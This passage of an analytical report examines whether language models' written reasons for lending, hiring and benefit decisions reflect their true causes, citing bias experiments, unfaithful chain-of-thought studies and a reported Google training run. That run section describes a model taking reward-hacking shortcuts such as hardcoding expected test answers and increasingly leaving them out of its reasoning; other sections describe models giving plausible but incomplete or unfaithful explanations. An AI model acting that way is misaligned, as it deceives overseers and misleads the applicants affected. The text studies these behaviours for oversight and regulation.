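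The experiment also offers limited evidence on whether having to give reasons can change decisions. With Meta's company details and a bare yes-or-no answer, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write their reasoning first, but this effect was fragile. The gap came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%, although the researchers had to use an older Claude model for that condition. Legal notices also follow the decision, so a lender could comply by asking the model for reasons afterwards, when they can no longer affect it.

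The more reliable remedy changed the model directly. Karvonen and Marks found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and held them at a neutral midpoint while the models ran. This cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in the four open models they tested.

Newer models' reasoning may be more faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) tested models with pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% in one production model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

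Those low rates may not carry over to credit or hiring. A comparison of two quantities has a right answer, and a model that reasons carefully will tend to find it. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs the intermediate steps to reach its answer. A model can reject a résumé without those steps, and almost any résumé contains a respectable reason to do so. Similarly, most refused credit applicants have some real weakness that a letter could mention.

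### Explaining decisions made by separate rules

These tests had to infer what caused a decision by changing inputs and rerunning the model. If a separate set of written rules makes the decision, anyone with the rules and the application can work out exactly why the application failed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) used this method to grade explanations by 20 language models. It covered seven rule systems, including American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the models had access to the rules when they wrote their explanations.

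For refusals with several possible grounds, 74% to 97% of explanations named a ground that applied, depending on the model. But an accurate explanation could still omit another ground that the applicant needed to know about. In one case, a family had assets above the public housing limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to disqualify them. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. The family could bring its assets below the limit, apply again and be refused because of the home.

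Arunkumar V therefore also checked whether any change to the cited facts could reverse the refusal. Between 23% and 99% of explanations passed, again depending on the model, and the five leading commercial models scored 92% or more. Another language model, used as a judge, approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct. A strong judge model detected the failing explanations when asked whether acting on them would work. Asking models to list every rule that caused the refusal helped every open model that had room to improve.

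In the housing case, the rules show exactly what the explanation omitted. A lender that lets a language model decide has no such rules to check the explanation against. It can still require the model to list every reason, but a longer list from the same model would be no easier to check for omissions.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Those tests compared finished models' explanations with their decisions. A case at Google shows what can happen when training rewards or penalizes the explanation itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of code that calculates them.

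During the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Both figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The first figure measures only vocabulary, and the second covers only cases in which the model took a shortcut.

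Neither figure shows whether the model took fewer shortcuts overall. If the number of shortcuts had fallen from 100 to 30, for instance, 36.4% of 30 would be 11 unmentioned shortcuts, the same as at the start. Google therefore also examined the solutions themselves and found that features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, the number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%. The vocabulary fell much more, so someone who judged the run by that alone would have thought it a great success. The vocabulary may have fallen more because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly, or wrote less about shortcuts it considered and didn't take.

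In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to write less about shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more shortcuts, because models can also learn them in ordinary training. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* also reports that earlier studies disagree about whether this kind of training makes written reasoning less informative. Another run might therefore not show an effect of the same size.

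### How far the comparison with law goes

A legal duty to explain differs from Google's penalty because a lender can be fined for giving a false reason, while the published accounts of the run mention no penalty for leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning. The lender also has staff who know the rule and can change the model before any applicant gets a letter.

Suppose a lender earns an extra $400,000 a year by using profession in its model, because the predictions are better. Honestly citing profession as a reason would cost it $600,000 a year in complaints and lawsuits, and the fine for giving false reasons is $10 million.

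| Lender's choice | Cost with a 2% chance of a fine | Cost with a 5% chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Use profession and cite it | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Use profession and cite income | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Stop using profession | $400,000 | $400,000 |

A lender interested only in money gives false reasons in the first case and changes its model in the second. The duty and the fine are the same in both, but a regulator is more likely to discover in the second case that the letter doesn't match the model.

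Part of Google's result carries over to law, but only where an authority reacts to awkward reasons and rarely tests whether comfortable ones are true. Such an authority puts pressure on what lenders admit but little on what their models do, so it should expect fewer admissions and can't take the drop as a sign of better decisions. The German authorities that fined companies over unexplained card refusals apparently judged the explanations without testing the models. A regulator that reruns decisions with changed inputs makes it riskier for lenders to give false reasons, and Google's run had no comparable check.

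A threefold rise in the share of unmentioned shortcuts in one small training run can't be used to estimate how many lenders would mislead applicants. The rise happened because training made the better-scoring kinds of text more common, and no one at Google chose it. A lender that cites income to avoid complaints about profession, however, has made a decision for which a court can hold it responsible.

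The comparison becomes much closer if a lender trains the language model that writes its letters. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* uses reinforcement learning for mortgage approvals, adjusting a model towards outputs that earn a higher score. If a lender based that score on compliance staff's ratings of how acceptable each explanation sounded, the legal duty to explain would affect the model by rewarding acceptable-sounding text. Letters could then become less accurate without anyone at the lender intending it. The staff would think the letters were steadily improving, and so would an examiner who read only the letters.

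In response, Google stopped penalising what its models write in their reasoning. A lender can't do the same with its letters, because they must be accurate by law. But it can score each stated reason by comparing it with the measured effect of the input it cites, so that a smooth but false reason scores lower. The score would be only as good as the measurement, and the lender would still choose the reference group.
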